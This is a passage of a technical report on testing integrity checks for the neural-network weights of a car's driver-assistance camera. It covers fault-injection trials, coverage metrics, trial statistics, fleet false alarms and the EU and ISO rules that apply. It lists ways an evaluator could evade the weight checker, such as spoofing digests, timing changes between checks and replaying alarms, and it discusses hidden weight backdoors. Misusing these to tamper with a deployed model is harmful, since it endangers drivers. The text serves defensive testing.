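The tester can rewrite the weight file in flash with a programming tool and alter working memory through the hypervisor or the chip's debug port. A write may stay in the processor's cache, so the tester should confirm that the memory itself has changed. Testing error correction requires a memory controller that can create faulty bits, because an ordinary write updates the check bits to match the new data.

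| Change the tester makes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| One random bit in the main model's loaded weights | Alarm and a checked backup within half a second, then a successful reload |
| One bit in a bias or scale | The same |
| One bit in the accelerator's copy only | The same |
| The same bit in both loaded copies | Assistance off, driver warned |
| The weight file in flash, with the car parked | The camera refuses the file and restores the golden copy |
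| An old update with a valid signature | The camera rejects it and keeps the current version |
| A power cut halfway through a genuine update | The camera restarts with a complete, valid version |
| A genuine update | No alarm |
| A weight changed and then restored between two readings | The tester records the result, even if the designers accept this risk |
| The security processor switched off | The brake controller treats the missing heartbeat as an alarm |

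For each trial, the tester should record five results separately:

- whether the system detected the change
- the time from the change to the alarm
- which copies received the alarm
- what the brake controller did
- whether the restored weights matched their signed digests

An external clock should measure the time, because the camera's own log may be wrong or incomplete. The longest time matters more than the average, but a short demonstration probably won't include it. If the checker reads the blocks in a new random order every six frames, the longest wait is 11 frames, which happens for only about one random change in 216. A demonstration with 20 changes has about a 9 per cent chance of including such a wait, and 10,000 trials should include about 46.

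### From a threat to a test

In the Delft doctoral thesis *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors*, Köylü (2023) divides security testing into three steps. The tester decides what an attacker wants and can do, turns this into specific faults, and chooses how to score the results. Reliability testing has similar steps, but its faults come from causes such as radiation and ageing. Köylü writes that evaluation is well established in reliability work but "usually an afterthought in computer security".

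For neural networks, the thesis describes three levels of protection:

- With no protection, the attacker can gain enough privileges to write any value anywhere in memory.
- With low to medium protection, the attacker can use a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. This changes some data, but the attacker can't choose exactly where.
- With high protection, the attacker has to use something like Rowhammer, which flips bits at random places around the target.

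The last assumption understates the threat to the camera, because Rowhammer attackers can search for weak cells in advance and influence where the system places the weights. The tests should therefore flip deliberately chosen bits as well as random ones.

The coverage a test reports depends on which score is used. Köylü counts a run towards detection coverage if the detector notices at least one fault. Top-1 coverage also counts runs in which the detector misses the faults but the network's top-ranked answer is still correct. Suppose a tester alters the weights in 1,000 trials and the system detects the change in 900. If the network still answers correctly in 80 of the other 100, detection coverage is 90 per cent and top-1 coverage is 98 per cent.

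The higher figure is reasonable for accidental faults but misleading for a weight alarm. A backdoor leaves ordinary answers correct, so top-1 coverage would count an undetected backdoor as a success. The builder should report detection coverage and the network's accuracy separately.

### Random faults and deliberate attackers

Testing with random weight changes works well for finding ordinary bugs, such as a block the checker never reads. It is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, because an attacker looks for the few changes the method misses.

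Some results described earlier show the difference between random faults and deliberate attacks. In the Torino tests, one encryption mode with a padding check caught nearly every random fault, but an attacker can pass the same check by swapping two stored blocks. In the CoarseHammer study, a typical random flip did no measurable harm, while a few dozen flips in the right arrays usually reduced a network's accuracy to chance.

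Even a test with real attacks can be too easy if the attacker ignores the defence. HASHTAG detected every attack in its main tests, but its designers had set the number of checked layers to guarantee this result. A fair test would fix the number of layers first and then run new attacks, including some that avoid the checked layers.

BitShield's designers tested it against an attacker who knew the method. When that attacker could avoid more of the bits that affected the check, about twice as many attacks on the weights succeeded. The higher figure is more useful to a buyer.

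The camera's maker should hire an independent evaluator and supply the weights, source code, memory layout and rules for choosing the next block, but not the secret keys or the random numbers that set the reading order. A system that is safe only while its method stays secret will stop being safe once someone takes a camera apart.

The evaluator could try to:

- change an array that has no digest
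- time a change so that it falls between two readings
- send the security processor the digest of a clean copy
- run the model from an altered copy elsewhere in memory
- alter the backup first, then trigger an alarm on the main model
- replay an old alarm, or block a new one
- force repeated alarms that keep the assistance switched off

A further test could give the evaluator the keys from one camera. That camera may then fail, but every other camera should still reject forged weights and messages.

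If the evaluator can't bypass the system in six weeks, that result depends on their skill, tools and time. It can't be turned into a miss rate, because the attempts aren't a random sample of future attacks.

### How many trials are enough

For random changes, a miss rate does make sense. Suppose the true chance of missing a change is p and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

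(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 10,000 trials, the limit is about 0.03 per cent, or 3 in 10,000. Each miss raises it.

| Misses in 10,000 trials | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.105% |

If each trial takes ten seconds, including the repair, one camera can run 10,000 trials in about 28 hours. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below one in a million requires three million trials, which would take 30 cameras about 12 days.

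The trials have to be independent. Flipping the same bit 10,000 times in the same conditions provides little more evidence than flipping it once. If the builder fixes a bug after a miss, the count of trials has to restart from zero.

The limit also applies only to the kind of change tested. Suppose a programming mistake leaves a 100-byte array of scales without a digest. The model takes up about 4.2 MB, so a random change lands in that array about once in 42,000 trials. A test of 10,000 random changes therefore has only a 21 per cent chance of finding the mistake. The other 79 per cent of the time, the system passes with no misses, even though an attacker could change the scales without being detected.

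The tester can avoid this by also changing every block and every small array at least once. Testing 1,024 blocks at ten seconds each takes less than three hours.

A SHA-256 check practically never misses a changed block by chance. A miss therefore points to a specific fault, such as an unread block or a lost message, and the builder should find the cause instead of accepting a low miss rate.

### False alarms across a fleet

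A false-alarm rate that looks negligible in one car can cause trouble every day in a large fleet. Suppose a million cars each drive for an hour a day, and the system raises a false alarm on one frame in a billion. At 30 frames a second:

frames per car per day = 30 × 3,600 = 108,000

false alarms per day = 108,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 108

One car would have a false alarm about every 25 years, so its owner would probably never see one, but the manufacturer would have 108 a day across all its cars. If every alarm stopped the car, 108 driverless cars would stop each day for no reason, some perhaps on motorways. If the car instead switched to a backup that had passed its own check, most passengers wouldn't notice.

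False alarms also make real attacks harder to find. If one car a month is attacked, its alarm arrives among more than 3,200 false ones. The saved evidence, such as the altered block, then has to be good enough for software to sort the alarms.

By the same formula, the maker needs about three billion frames without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below one in a billion frames. Running 100 cameras continuously produces that many frames in nearly 12 days. The test should include heat, vibration, low battery voltage and heavy processor load, because false alarms come from misreads, late messages and similar faults.

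False alarms caused by updates need to be counted separately. If one update in 1,000 sets off the alarm, sending a new model to a million cars causes 1,000 false alarms, possibly in one night. About 3,000 test updates without a false alarm would support a rate below one in 1,000.

### What the standards ask for

NIST released the final version of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) in May 2018. These non-binding guidelines cover protection, detection and recovery for a device's built-in software.

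In the 2017 draft, Regenscheid extends the same treatment to "critical data", meaning data that the device needs to start and run properly, that changes its behaviour, and that survives a restart. The examples are settings and policies, such as the order in which a computer tries its drives at start-up, not model weights. A weight file in flash fits the definition fairly well, but the loaded copy doesn't, because it disappears when the power goes off. A builder could therefore treat the weight file as critical data and still never check the weights in use.

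Two of the draft's rules make good tests for the camera. The device must treat information from ordinary software as untrusted, so the security processor shouldn't accept a digest that the main operating system computed. The component that checks updates must also survive a power cut during a write to flash.

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covering hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. In the software part of the 2018 edition, the closest thing to weights is calibration data, the values engineers set after building the program. The standard lists plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes as ways to detect unintended changes to this data. A CRC would be a suitable error-detecting code for accidental changes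 but not for attacks.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers deliberate attacks on vehicles. The manufacturer lists the assets that need protection, works out how someone could attack them and rates the risks. Because the manufacturer writes the list, a reviewer should check that it includes the weights, scales and reference values and gives integrity as a property to protect. The contract should name the edition of each ISO standard, since ISO revises its standards.

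### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to other devices or networks. These products must protect stored data, programs and configuration from changes "not authorised by the user" and "report on corruptions". Model weights are stored data, though the list of requirements doesn't name them. The products must keep essential functions available after an incident, and manufacturers must test the products' security regularly.

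The wording refers to the user's authorisation, whereas the camera's definition depends on the manufacturer's signature. A manufacturer covered by the Act should probably also record that the user accepted an update or left automatic updates switched on.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. An alarm that leads to the discovery of a real attack could therefore trigger this duty. The Act also places hypervisors in a class of important products that face stricter assessment, but containing a hypervisor doesn't by itself put a product in that class.

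*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act makes some ethical principles binding for high-risk AI systems. The rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups or fail-safe plans for this.

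Article 15 doesn't mention weights either. It defines "model poisoning" as manipulating pre-trained components used in training, which happens before the finished model reaches the device. An attack on stored weights fits better under the general rule on unauthorised alteration, and an accidental bit flip under the rule on faults.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

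Some products are outside one or both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 changes moved machinery into the same group as cars under the AI Act.

| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act |
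|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance camera in an approved car | Excluded | Only through vehicle rules |
| Factory robot | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | Only through machinery rules |
| Medical imaging device | Excluded | From 2 August 2028, if high-risk |
| Home security camera | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027, if its use is high-risk |

UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new cars, places cybersecurity duties on the carmaker, including managing risks from its suppliers. A separate camera maker is therefore bound only through the carmaker's demands. According to the EU, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can help a factory robot satisfy the machinery rules on protection against corruption.

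None of the EU provisions described here sets a checking interval, a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of trials, so the builder has to choose and justify these figures.

### A reviewer's checklist

The evidence should come from the version that will go on sale. The builder should repeat the affected trials after a change to the model format, the checking code, the hypervisor or the chip.

| Question for the builder | Evidence to ask for |
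|---|---|
| Which changes must the system catch? | A threat model that lists the routes it covers, and those it leaves out with reasons |
| Do the digests cover everything the model depends on? | A list of all weights, biases, scales, labels and code, with a trial that changed each one |
| Does the checker read the copy that the accelerator uses? | A trial that altered only that copy |
| Can malware stop or deceive the checker? | Results from an evaluator with full control of the main operating system |
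| How often does the system miss random changes? | A log of every trial, including its location and time, and the 95 per cent limit |
| What can an informed attacker do? | An independent report on what the evaluator knew, tried and achieved, and how long it took |
| How late can the alarm be? | The longest calculated time and the longest time on an external clock |
| Does the alarm reach the actuator? | Recorded brake commands from trials on the bench |
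| What happens if both copies change? | Trials with the same change in both and with different changes in each |
| Are updates safe? | Trials with genuine, old, forged and interrupted updates |
| Does recovery work? | Matching digests after a restore, the saved evidence, and a trial with a damaged golden copy |
| How many false alarms will the fleet have? | Hours tested, alarms seen, and the upper limit multiplied by the size of the fleet |
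| Did the builder remove the test access? | A failed attempt to use the debug port on a production camera |
| Which standards and laws apply? | A table that links each clause to a test result, with the edition or date of each text |
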